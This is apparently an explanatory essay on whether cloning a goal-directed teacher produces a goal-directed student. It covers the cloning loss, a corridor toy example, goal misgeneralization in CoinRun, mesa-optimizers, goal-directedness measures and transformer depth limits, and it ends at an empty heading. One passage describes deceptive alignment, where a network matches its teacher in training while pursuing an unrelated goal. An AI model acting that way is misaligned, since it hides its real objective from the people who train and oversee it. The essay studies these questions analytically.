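# Whether Behavioral Cloning of a Goal-Directed Teacher Produces a Goal-Directed Student

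## Behavioral cloning and what its loss leaves undetermined

Behavioral cloning trains a model, called the student, to copy the actions of another system, called the teacher. An engineer records the situations the teacher meets and the action it takes in each, then trains the student to give the same action in the same situation. The method is part of the wider field of imitation learning, and *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces it back to 1964. Engineers have since used imitation learning to train self-driving cars, model helicopters, robots and game players. Training a language model on text that another model wrote has the same form, with the text so far as the situation and the next word or piece of a word as the action.

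Many teachers pursue a goal. A chess engine, for example, examines many continuations to find a winning move, and a student can learn to reproduce its moves without anyone building a search into the student. The trained student may search for good moves itself, it may only predict what the engine would play, as a commentator can, or it may store the engine's past answers in compressed form. Researchers disagree about this, partly because the training procedure does not determine which one results.

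### The loss

The recording is a list of pairs $(s_i, a_i)$, each a situation and the teacher's action in it. The student is a policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$: a rule that gives a probability for each action in each situation. In current practice a neural network usually computes it. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make one number, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

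The behavioral cloning loss is minus the average log-probability that the student gives to the teacher's action. With natural logarithms, a student that gives the teacher's action a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39 on that state-action pair. The loss is 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 and zero at a probability of 1.

Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, write the same quantity as an average over the situations that the teacher itself visits, in the proportions in which it visits them. Those situations and their frequencies make up the training distribution. Call the frequency of a situation $d(s)$ and the teacher's own policy $\pi^*$. Given plenty of data, the loss splits into two parts:

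$$L(\pi) = \sum_s d(s)\,\Big[\,H\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

The entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable the teacher's choice is and does not depend on the student. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the mismatch between the teacher's and student's probabilities and is zero exactly when they agree. A student that minimizes the loss therefore matches the teacher's probabilities wherever $d(s)$ is above zero. States where $d(s)$ is zero add nothing to the sum, so the student's behavior there does not affect the loss. The loss also depends on the student only through its output probabilities, so two networks that compute the same probabilities in quite different ways have the same loss.

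A network can produce very strange outputs where its loss doesn't constrain them. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the judgments of Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine. One network learned to estimate the value of legal moves and received no training signal about illegal ones. In normal play, the researchers let it choose only among legal moves. When they let it choose from all 1,968 moves in their notation, it picked a legal one on 0.5% of test positions. Another network, trained by cloning, picked a legal move on 99.5%. The cloning loss covers every move in the notation, because raising the probability of the engine's move lowers the probability of the rest.

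### Teachers and targets

A teacher is goal-directed, as the term is used here, if it chooses actions because of what they are likely to achieve. Stockfish qualifies because it searches through future positions for strong ones. An agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) is a less obvious case. The teacher in *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo et al., 2015) learned Atari games this way. It estimates the future score that each available action would bring and takes the action with the highest estimate. Data can also come from people who plan. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) uses a policy cloned from large collections of human chess games to predict how likely a person is to make each move.

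The loss does not include the teacher's goal, so its formula is the same even for a teacher that chooses actions at random. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define the expert as an arbitrary policy that need not be optimal.

Training data varies in how much of the teacher's output it includes. The simplest data includes only the chosen action, which discards a lot of information. When two options are nearly equal, the teacher still has to choose one, and the student is trained as if the other were wrong. Ruoss and colleagues found that a small network cloned from Stockfish's best moves solved 65.7% of test puzzles, while a network of the same size, trained on about as many positions to predict Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances, solved 77.5%. They attribute the gap mainly to the lost information. However, the second network also compares the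 positions after every legal move before it chooses, so the training data is not the only difference between the two.

A student trained on the teacher's full distribution over actions learns something about how the teacher ranks the moves it did not make. Rusu and colleagues turned their agent's score estimates into probabilities and compared training a student on these with training it on the top action alone. The full distribution produced the better student on all four games they tried. In Breakout, that student reached 94.7% of the teacher's score, against 77.6% for the student trained only on top actions.

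The third kind of target is the teacher's written working. If the teacher is a search program, the recording can include the intermediate steps of the search, and the student has to produce those steps before it produces the action. Yang and colleagues call this procedure cloning. Their loss adds a term for each step, $-\log p(x_\ell \mid x_{<\ell}, s)$, where $x_\ell$ is the step and $x_{<\ell}$ are the steps before it. In one of their tasks, navigating a maze, the steps record which squares the search has reached and how it traces a path back from the goal. Training on these steps constrains the student far more than training on the final action alone. But the steps are still outputs, and the loss does not determine the computation inside the network that produces each one.

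### Three students in a corridor

In a toy example, a teacher moves through a corridor five squares long and two lanes wide. The squares of the lower lane are numbered 1 to 5 from the left, and a coin lies in square 5. The teacher starts in square 1 and can step left, right, up or down. It searches for the shortest route to the coin, takes the first step of that route, and repeats until it arrives. It therefore steps right four times. Every run records the same four situations (the teacher in square 1, 2, 3 or 4, with the coin in square 5), each paired with the action "right".

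Now consider three students.

- **A lookup table.** It has one entry for each complete picture of the corridor. Minimizing the loss fills each entry with the share of times the teacher took each action in that picture. Here that means "right" with probability 1 in four entries. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) points out that cloning has no information about the teacher's action in states the recording never visits. Suppose the table picks at random there.
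- **A "move right" rule.** It outputs "right" with probability 1 and ignores its input.
- **A planner.** It finds the coin in the picture, searches for the shortest route to it and outputs the first step.

Each student gives probability 1 to "right" in all four recorded situations. Since $-\log 1 = 0$, each has a loss of exactly zero, the lowest possible. A million more recordings from the same corridor would leave the three tied, but changing the corridor separates them.

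| Change | Lookup table | "Move right" rule | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in square 1, walker starts in square 3 | No entry; wanders at random | Walks away from the coin to the right-hand wall | Takes two steps left to the coin |
| Block in square 3, coin still in square 5 | No entry; wanders at random | Stops at square 2 and pushes against the block | Goes round by the upper lane, six steps in all |
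| Corridor of eight squares, coin in square 8 | No entry; wanders at random | Reaches the coin | Reaches the coin |

In the longer corridor, the table fails, but the rule and the planner both reach the coin. Someone who ran only that test might conclude that a student following the rule was looking for the coin, since it reached one at a distance it had never met in training. The other two changes, adding the block and moving the coin, separate the rule from this planner, though for different reasons. A second planner that searches just as well but aims for the right-hand end of the lower lane also has zero loss. It goes round the block, but it walks away from a coin on the left. The block therefore tests whether the student plans, and the moved coin tests which goal it plans for.

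How a student behaves on new cases depends more on its details than on whether it is called a table or a planner. A table indexed by square number alone, with no record of where the coin is, would walk past a moved coin just as the rule does, and would run out of entries at square 5 of the longer corridor. A planner that searches only four steps ahead, which was enough in training, would find no coin from square 1 of the longer corridor, or from square 1 when the block is in place. It would appear to fail as badly as the table. Failure on a new case is therefore weak evidence that a student does not plan.

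Wider data would break some of these ties. The engineer can also record situations that the teacher would not reach by itself, since *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a teacher network can in principle be queried in any state. Suppose that in 2 of every 100 recorded situations the coin is on the walker's left and the teacher steps left. The best that a student that ignores its input can now do is to give "right" 98% and "left" 2% everywhere, for a loss of about 0.098. The planner and the table remain tied at zero loss, though the table needs a few more entries.

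### The same ambiguity in a trained network

The closest published experiment to the corridor used reinforcement learning, so it bears on cloning only by analogy. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They then made the end wall passable, and all 114 times the agent reached it, it passed through and kept moving right. This fits "move right" better than a plan to reach the wall, although the agent also had to dodge and jump, which the simple rule in the corridor could not produce.

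The reward in that experiment, like the cloning loss, did not distinguish between goals that led to the same behavior in training, since getting the coin and getting to the end earned identical scores. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Success rates alone can mislead about whether an agent is seeking the coin. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a script that only runs and jumps to the right got it in 55.50%.

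If many students fit the data equally well, something other than the data must determine which one training produces. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe the general case as two settings of a network's parameters that both do well in training but differ on the test. Which setting training reaches depends on the network's inductive biases (its built-in leaning toward some solutions over others) and on chance, such as its random initial parameter values. The loss does not show whether those biases favor tables, rules or planners. That is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between networks and tasks.

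### Three separate questions

"Did the student become goal-directed?" therefore runs together three questions that need different evidence.

Testing the student on fresh recordings of the teacher, drawn from the training distribution, shows directly what it does in familiar situations, because the test measures what training improved. However, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that a low loss on held-out data does not guarantee success at the task. De Haan and colleagues describe a driving student that brakes only when the brake light on its own dashboard is on. Recordings of the teacher would not reveal this flaw.

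The table, the rule and the planner would behave differently in new situations, so testing the student there can rule some of them out. The student's own mistakes also put it in new situations. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the standard argument that if the student errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step and never recovers, its total shortfall over $H$ steps can grow as $\epsilon H^2$.

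A student's behavior does not determine what it computes between the situation and the action. Suppose someone ran the planner in every corridor that could ever come up and stored its answers in a table. The table would pass every test the planner passes, but it would not be an optimizer as *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines the term, because it does not search internally for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. No real network could hold such a table for chess or for conversation, so behavior is still evidence about the computation behind it. The strength of that evidence depends on how else a network of limited size could have produced the same behavior, and on what researchers find when they look inside.

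## What it means to call a student goal-directed

Researchers define goal-directedness either structurally, by the computation inside a system, or behaviorally, by only what the system does. A cloned student can meet one definition but not the other, although everyday talk about goals does not distinguish them.

### Optimizers and bottle caps

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through options, such as outputs, plans or policies, for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. The definition depends on this search, not on how the system's outputs relate to its inputs. A program that compares routes by length and returns the shortest one is an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the designer, rather than the cap, compared ways of holding water.

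In machine learning, the training procedure takes the designer's place. This procedure is usually gradient descent, which searches for network parameters that give a low loss. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer. If the resulting network also runs a search, they call the network a mesa-optimizer and the objective of its search the mesa-objective. In behavioral cloning, the base objective is to match the teacher's actions. The mesa-objective could be the teacher's goal or any other goal that leads to the same actions in training. A network could even match the teacher as a means to an unrelated end, which is a form of what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment.

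A student may also have no mesa-objective at all. Evolution selected plants for their success at reproducing, but Hubinger and colleagues describe plants as running heuristics that evolution selected, without pursuing any goal themselves. Similarly, training could optimize a cloned student to act like a planner without making it plan.

### Stances, agents and devices

Much of the behavioral work starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between several strategies for predicting what a system will do. An observer taking the physical stance uses the laws of physics and the system's makeup. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent and predicts that it will act on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. On Dennett's view, a system can be said to have goals when the intentional stance predicts its behavior well, even if nobody has found those goals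 inside it.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict the path of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of it.

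They then turned the choice of stance into a calculation. An observer sees only a sequence of inputs and actions and compares two families of explanation. An agent is described by a goal, and it usually takes the best action for that goal. A device is described by a rule that maps inputs to actions. If the observer starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

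where $M_g$ is the probability of the observed actions averaged over the agents, and $M_d$ is the same average over the devices. The test was a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. The devices were small lookup tables whose entries depended on the kind of cell ahead and the last move. When the system followed the walls, the calculation favored a device, even though an onlooker might say it wanted to avoid them. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the calculation favored an agent by about 940 to 1. A clumsy route to the blue balloon, 66 steps where 36 would have done, still came out as an agent's.

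Another of their examples is much closer to a trained student. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contains a policy network that proposes moves and plays at a high level even without the program's tree search. Orseau and colleagues call this network entirely reactive. But a mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of seemingly arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win" is short and useful. The intentional stance therefore suits the network whether or not it does anything like a search internally.

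### A score for behavior

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) develops the same idea into a graded score, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A researcher proposes a utility function $U$, which assigns a number to each outcome, and measures how much better they can predict the policy's actions by assuming it pursues $U$ than by guessing at random.

The hypothesis has to make predictions for mediocre agents as well as perfect ones. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, the method therefore takes the policy that achieves it while remaining as random as possible. For a single decision, these policies have the form

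$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, U(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta\, U(s,a')}}$$

Here $U(s,a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\beta$ sets the level of competence. At $\beta = 0$ the policy chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. (For a sequence of decisions, a value that includes later utility takes the place of $U(s,a)$.) With $|A|$ available actions, the score of a policy $\pi$ is

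$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big]$$

The first logarithm measures how well the goal hypothesis predicted the action the policy took, and the second measures how well a uniform guess predicted it. The maximum selects the level of competence that fits best. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

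Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, worth 1 and 0, and picks the better one 90% of the time. The best fit is $\beta = \ln 9$, or about 2.2, because $\pi_\beta$ then also picks the better action 90% of the time. Its average log-probability is $0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1 = -0.325$, compared with $\ln 0.5 = -0.693$ for a uniform guess. The policy's score is the difference, about 0.37 nats, which in this case equals $\ln 2$ minus the policy's entropy. A policy that is always right scores 0.69, and a coin flip scores zero. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that heads toward its cheese 80% of the time, which scores 0.19. A policy that picks the *worse* action 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because avoiding the better action that consistently is just as unlikely to be an accident.

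If we replace the policy with a lookup table that lists "better action 0.9, worse action 0.1", the table also scores 0.37, because the formula depends only on probabilities and utilities. The same holds for any student that exactly matches the teacher's probabilities in every situation the teacher visits. If it starts where the teacher starts, it will visit the same situations equally often, so every term in the sum will be the same. A perfect copy therefore has the same behavioral goal-directedness as the teacher by definition, for every utility function. This does not show that the copy is structurally goal-directed, because the formula does not depend on how the policy computes its probabilities.

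The guarantee holds only where the student matches the teacher. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they act differently in the starting state, because they then spend their time in different states. A student that matches the teacher closely except for one early mistake could therefore score very differently from the teacher.

### Block's machine

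In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine meant to show that behavior is not enough for intelligence. Its programmers write out every typed conversation up to some fixed length in which one side's replies are all sensible. After each message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the conversation so far and types the next line. The machine would converse as sensibly as its programmers could, but Block concluded that it was no more intelligent than a toaster and that any intelligence in its replies was the programmers'.

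This becomes a case of cloning if a skilled negotiator who wants a low price writes all the replies. The machine would then haggle, change its approach when a seller refused, and walk away at the right moment. By any purely behavioral measure, it would be as goal-directed as the negotiator. But it is not an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because nothing in it compares replies by the price they lead to. The negotiator did all of that earlier. The machine does search its list for an entry that matches the conversation so far, and matching could count as an objective, but that would make it an optimizer of matching rather than of price.

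An intervention would reveal the difference. Changing a planning negotiator's internal objective from a low price to a quick deal would change its replies across all conversations at once. Block's machine has no part that could be changed to do this, so someone would have to rewrite its entries one by one.

A defender of the behavioral view can answer that such a lookup table is impossible to build, so intuitions about it are weak evidence. A vocabulary of a thousand words allows $10^{300}$ strings of a hundred words, and even a tiny fraction of those is far too many to store. A real student therefore can't be a lookup table, but it isn't necessarily a planner, because planning is only one of many ways to compress a table.

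### Too narrow and too wide

Hubinger and colleagues admit that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherently pursuing an objective. A large enough collection of heuristics might reach an outcome despite most obstacles without comparing options. The goal might also have no single location. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that different systems, or even different parts of one system, can implement the same goal in very different ways. They cite a study of mice whose brain cells tracked progress through a task rather than a particular goal. They add that part of a goal can lie outside the system, as when a mouse is looking for cheese but represents only "something yellow".

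These objections count against requiring an explicit search, but they are compatible with a looser structural definition. A system is structurally goal-directed if it has internal parts, perhaps many of them, that represent a goal and select actions by their expected effect on it. An optimizer is the clearest example. Block's machine still doesn't qualify, because no part of it represents the price.

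Behavioral definitions have the opposite problem, because any behavior maximizes some function. As Hubinger and colleagues note, even bricks and bottle caps perfectly maximize a function that equals 1 if they do what they in fact do and 0 otherwise. MEG has a version of this problem. If the class of utility functions is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score when utility is defined over its actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility over outcomes, such as positions in a grid. The score then depends on which outcomes the researcher chose, and they concede that we would learn little from it about a language model if the outcome were the text the model writes.

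Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score only shows how well some formal model fits a system. If a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, its goal might be that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and the run is consistent with all three. In another of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so random movement looks the same as pursuit.

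The black hole objection is less damaging than it looks, because MEG is zero for every policy when all actions have the same utility. MacDermott and colleagues read a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that there is none. The objection about cheese is harder to answer. No finite set of observations will narrow a goal down to exactly one description. But observations can rule descriptions out, so a claim about goals can be false even when it is relative to a stated outcome. For example, a mouse that ignores a fresh piece of cheese after eating its fill was probably not after cheese as such.

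### Measurements in trained models

A low score can also have a duller explanation, which is that the system wasn't able to do better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, criticize earlier measures, MEG among them, for mixing up goal-directedness with capability. Their own measure is the extent to which a model uses the capabilities it has:

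$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of capabilities} - \text{random performance}}$$

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, and it could measure each block as often as it liked with a noisy ruler. The researchers separately tested how accurately it could estimate a block's height, then simulated the tower it would build if it always measured that accurately. The blocks were 5 to 10 cm high, so random towers average 15 cm. If a model could average 17 cm by fully using its skill but its towers average 16 cm, its score is 0.5, because it achieved half of the possible improvement over random towers.

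Most of the models, all available in early 2025, scored below 1. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a longer task. Those models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The distinction between skill and goal-directedness still matters for cloning, because a small student may play worse than its teacher for lack of skill, and this measure would not lower its score for that.

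In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, walk through text mazes to a goal square. Then they rotated, reflected and transposed the mazes, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes alter the moves the model needs but not the difficulty, and none significantly affected its performance, but adding a useless key did. In mazes with a key but no door to unlock, the model still reached the goal 98.9% of the time, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. When two routes were equally short and one passed a key, it took the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in matching mazes without one. "It pursues the goal square" is therefore a good but incomplete description of this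 model. It may collect keys out of habit, having learned from text in which keys are useful.

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that extract information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze and some of the upcoming moves. These results show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect goal-directedness from a system's internals. They defined it by how much more likely a policy is to arise from optimizing some reward than from random choice, and trained classifiers to estimate this in small decision problems. For language models they used a looser proxy, fine-tuning copies of Llama-2-7B with a training signal on either one token per text or all of them, and treating the sparser signal as the more goal-directed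 case. A classifier could tell the copies apart from their internal activations, even on a second set of math problems. It is doubtful that this measures goals, because the classifier may have learned the traces of two fine-tuning methods, neither of which necessarily produces a goal.

To challenge such methods, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and tested whether a classifier could identify a network's task from its raw weights. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that goals leave no unique mark inside a network. But the networks only sorted points into classes, and raw weights are hard to interpret, so the result is weak evidence about whether a larger network's activity might represent a goal.

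The strongest structural evidence so far comes from interventions. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave the 32-billion-parameter coding model Qwen-2.5-Coder a list of small programming tasks to do in order. They looked for attention heads, the components that bring information forward from earlier text, whose output carried the next task but not the code for it. They found 122. When they copied the heads' output from a run in one programming language into a run in another, the model usually wrote code for the copied task in the new language. In a further experiment with 250 heads, they let the heads read a different task list partway through, and the model switched to the other list's task about 94% of the time. (Another language model judged these results and gave credit for partial matches.)

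That kind of intervention would fail on Block's machine. Altering one internal representation redirected the model's behavior, and the model found suitable new code by itself. But the prompt had spelled out the tasks, and the experiment did not show the model comparing options by their results, so it doesn't establish that the model is an optimizer. The model also doesn't seem to carry a goal from one word to the next. Sen Sharma and colleagues find evidence that it instead keeps rereading the instructions and working out what remains to be done. They note that accounts of intention differ on whether this counts as having a goal.

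### Reaching the same outcome by new means

A practical test for a cloned student is whether it still reaches the same outcome by new means when circumstances change. The tester has to name the outcome in advance and describe it without reference to the student's actions, which excludes the function that every brick maximizes. The change has to make the old actions fail. In the longer corridor of the earlier example, "move right" still led to the coin, so success there was no evidence of a goal. The new situation should also lie outside the training data, so that the student can't repeat what the teacher did.

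Passing is a matter of degree. If someone opens a window, a thermostat runs the heating for longer and the room may stay warm. If the heater breaks, the thermostat does nothing more, whereas a person would fetch a blanket or close the window. Everitt and colleagues included a test of this kind, in which a model's tower of blocks collapses partway through and the model can either rebuild it or give up. One system can also have mixed results. Sen Sharma and colleagues' model could carry out the same task in a different language, but they report that models of this size do not reliably keep pursuing a goal when something unexpected gets in the way.

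A student that fails may only lack a skill, so the tester should check separately that it can carry out the new means when asked directly. A student that passes might still be using heuristics or a very large table, but these would have to cover more with every further change of circumstances. A student that represents the outcome and chooses actions by their effect on it needs nothing extra, as long as it still understands the situation.

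## The argument that predicting an optimizer requires optimizing

A student that predicts a chess engine's moves well in positions it has never met can't be reading them from a table, because the table would be too large. The argument that it must then do what the engine does has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The teacher's action depends on a search. The teacher compares options by what they lead to, and the comparison decides which one it takes.
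2. To predict that action in new situations, a student needs a computation of comparable power.
3. Training that lowers the loss far enough finds such a computation.
4. So a good enough student contains an optimizer.

A computation can be as powerful as a search without being one, so the conclusion follows only if nothing except a search could predict the optimizer.

### Where the argument comes from

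The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah once suggested imitation learning as a way to build an agent that behaves like another agent without being goal-directed. A commenter replied that if the original agent has goals, the imitator must become goal-directed too, because it couldn't otherwise predict what the original would do in a novel situation. The commenter added that an imitator that couldn't handle novel situations would be more like a tool than an agent.

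The best-known examples of how much ability prediction can require come from *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The person writing the page multiplies 89 by 97 to get 8,633, but a language model reads 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. With primes hundreds of digits long, the multiplication is still easy, but there is no known practical way to factor the product on an ordinary computer. His other example is a page of hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash function turns a text into a short scrambled code and is practically impossible to reverse, so the page is easy to write and almost impossible to predict. Yudkowsky concludes that a predictor may need more intelligence than whatever generated the data.

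The examples show that a predictor can need more ability than the author it predicts, but they support the argument about optimizers less than they seem to. The predictor needs extra ability because the author knew the two primes before they appeared on the page. A student cloned from a chess engine, by contrast, sees the same board as the engine. If the engine's choices aren't random, the student could predict them perfectly by running the same search, so it never needs more computation than the engine uses. How much less would be enough is an open question.

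Yudkowsky also writes that it would be surprising if GPTs came to think like humans, because their task is so different. His examples support the premise about how powerful a predictor must be, but they don't show what kind of computation provides that power.

### How often the search matters

Even an engine that searches millions of positions plays many moves that a student could predict without searching. If a king in check has only one legal move, knowing the rules is enough. If the opponent has just captured a queen and the engine can recapture, looking one move ahead usually gives the same answer as looking twenty ahead. An engineer could measure how often deeper search changes the engine's move by running the engine both normally and with its search cut to a single move, then counting the positions where the two versions disagree. A correct prediction can be evidence of deep search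 in the student only in those positions.

Other teachers search less. Rusu and colleagues' Atari agent, for example, doesn't simulate what would happen after each action. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge summarizes findings from cognitive science that people act almost entirely from habit when a task is familiar or their attention is elsewhere, and plan when a task is new and they have the energy. Recordings of human play therefore include habitual actions, which a student can match without planning.

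### Amortization

Where the search does decide the action, a student may still reach the same answer by another route. Millidge distinguishes direct from amortized optimization. Let $J(s,a)$ be the score of action $a$ in situation $s$. A direct optimizer solves each situation afresh:

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a J(s,a)$$

An amortized optimizer starts from a collection of solved cases. It fits a function $f_\phi$ to them by adjusting the parameters $\phi$ to reduce the total error $\ell$:

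$$\hat\phi = \arg\min_\phi \sum_i \ell\big(f_\phi(s_i),\, a^*(s_i)\big)$$

In a new situation, the trained model outputs $f_{\hat\phi}(s)$ without maximizing over actions. Cloning a teacher that searches has exactly this form, with the teacher's search supplying the solved cases. Producing those cases takes a lot of computation, but each later answer takes little. *Tutorial on Amortized Optimization* explains that the method exploits structure shared by similar problems and can be many orders of magnitude faster than solving each one from scratch.

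Amortized optimization has the drawback of depending on data. Millidge points out that a chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computing power, while an amortized player needs millions of games to train on. More computing power can also take a direct optimizer arbitrarily far from its earlier behavior, whereas an amortized one depends on how well its fitted function generalizes.

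Sometimes a shortcut lets the student predict the teacher in every case without looking ahead. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. From a pile of 21, a teacher that searched every possible line of play would follow 223,317 of them. A student could instead learn to divide the pile by four and remove the remainder. From 21 it takes one, leaving 20. Whatever the opponent then removes, the student can bring the pile down to 16, then 12, and so on to zero. (When the remainder is zero, the position is lost, and the student only has to copy the teacher's default move.) This rule predicts the teacher's move for every pile, including piles larger than any in the training data.

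Predicting an optimizer in new cases doesn't always require optimizing, because a rule can sometimes give the same answers. Nobody knows such a rule for chess, but a large network can store many common patterns and thousands of partial rules, each right in some positions. Ruoss and colleagues' cloned network solved most of its test puzzles in a single pass, though we can't tell from that result alone whether it looked ahead.

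The shortcut fails if the game changes so that whoever takes the last counter loses. From a pile of six, a student following the old rule takes two and leaves four. The opponent then takes three, and the student has to take the last counter. The searching teacher needs only the new definition of winning to find the right move, which is to take one.

### What a fixed number of layers allows

Yudkowsky notes that people often spend hours or days writing a text, while GPT-4 has to predict each next word in one pass through its layers, which he guesses amounts to 200 serial steps. Because a neural network's layers run one after another, their number limits how much searching it can do in the single pass that produces a move or a token.

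In a typical chess position, a player has about 35 legal moves. Looking four half-moves ahead, two by each side, means considering $35^4$ positions, or about 1.5 million. Looking six half-moves ahead means considering about 1.8 billion. In principle, a network with a few dozen layers could still search four half-moves ahead by evaluating all 1.5 million positions in parallel and then working back to the best first move. Picking the best of 35 options takes six rounds of pairwise comparison, so working back through four half-moves takes 24 rounds.

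Space is the tighter constraint here. The network would need to hold 1.5 million positions at once, although the current position takes fewer than a hundred characters to write down. Chess engines save work by skipping lines that earlier results have made irrelevant. With the moves in the best possible order, this reduces the number of positions to 2,449, but some of the work then has to wait for other results, which requires more layers. A student that looks ahead in one pass is therefore much more likely to follow a few promising lines than to search the whole tree.

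*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how long a chain of computation fits in one pass by counting elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, along the longest path from input to output. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, this path has at most $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$ operations, where $T$ is the length of the text. The limit is 11,662 operations for the longest text the model accepts, and doubling the text's length adds only 20. These figures are upper limits because a shorter path might compute the same function.

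A short path restricts what a network can compute only if the network's size is also limited. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a giant lookup table can compute any function with little depth. For networks of reasonable size, complexity theory suggests that some planning problems need a long chain of steps. Their example is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making in which the planner knows the possible states, the rewards and the chances of each outcome. Under widely believed conjectures, no circuit of reasonable size and low depth can solve this problem in general.

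*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys similar results for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Essentially all the known results show that transformers that write no intermediate steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates, where the number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length. Many problems that an ordinary computer solves quickly probably lie outside this class, but nobody has proved it.

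One such problem, central to finding a route, is determining whether two points in a graph are connected. *Let Me Think!* (2025) concludes that transformers of bounded depth and polynomial size probably cannot solve it directly. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that transformers can solve it if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. This works because a network that has computed which points are within one step of each other can use the result to compute which are within two steps, then four, then eight. Ten doublings cover any route through a maze of 1,000 squares. Making the network wider instead is a poor substitute, because the width would probably have to grow faster than any polynomial.

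These results are evidence against the existence of a single network that plans correctly in mazes of every size. They don't rule out search in a maze of 1,000 squares or on a chessboard, which always has 64 squares. They also concern the hardest cases, whereas a student's loss depends on the cases that come up. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe relating such results to the behavior of trained models as a central challenge.

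The depth limit is an obstacle for the argument about optimizers, because a student that can't fit the teacher's search into one pass must find a shortcut or make errors. Millidge thinks that a fixed-length pass with no loops makes powerful internal optimizers quite hard to form, though he expects that larger networks or new designs could change this. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) find that depth has grown slowly across open-weight models and mostly follows the number of layers. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the company's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth. Designs that pass hidden states instead of text from one step to the next could greatly increase depth.

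### Written working

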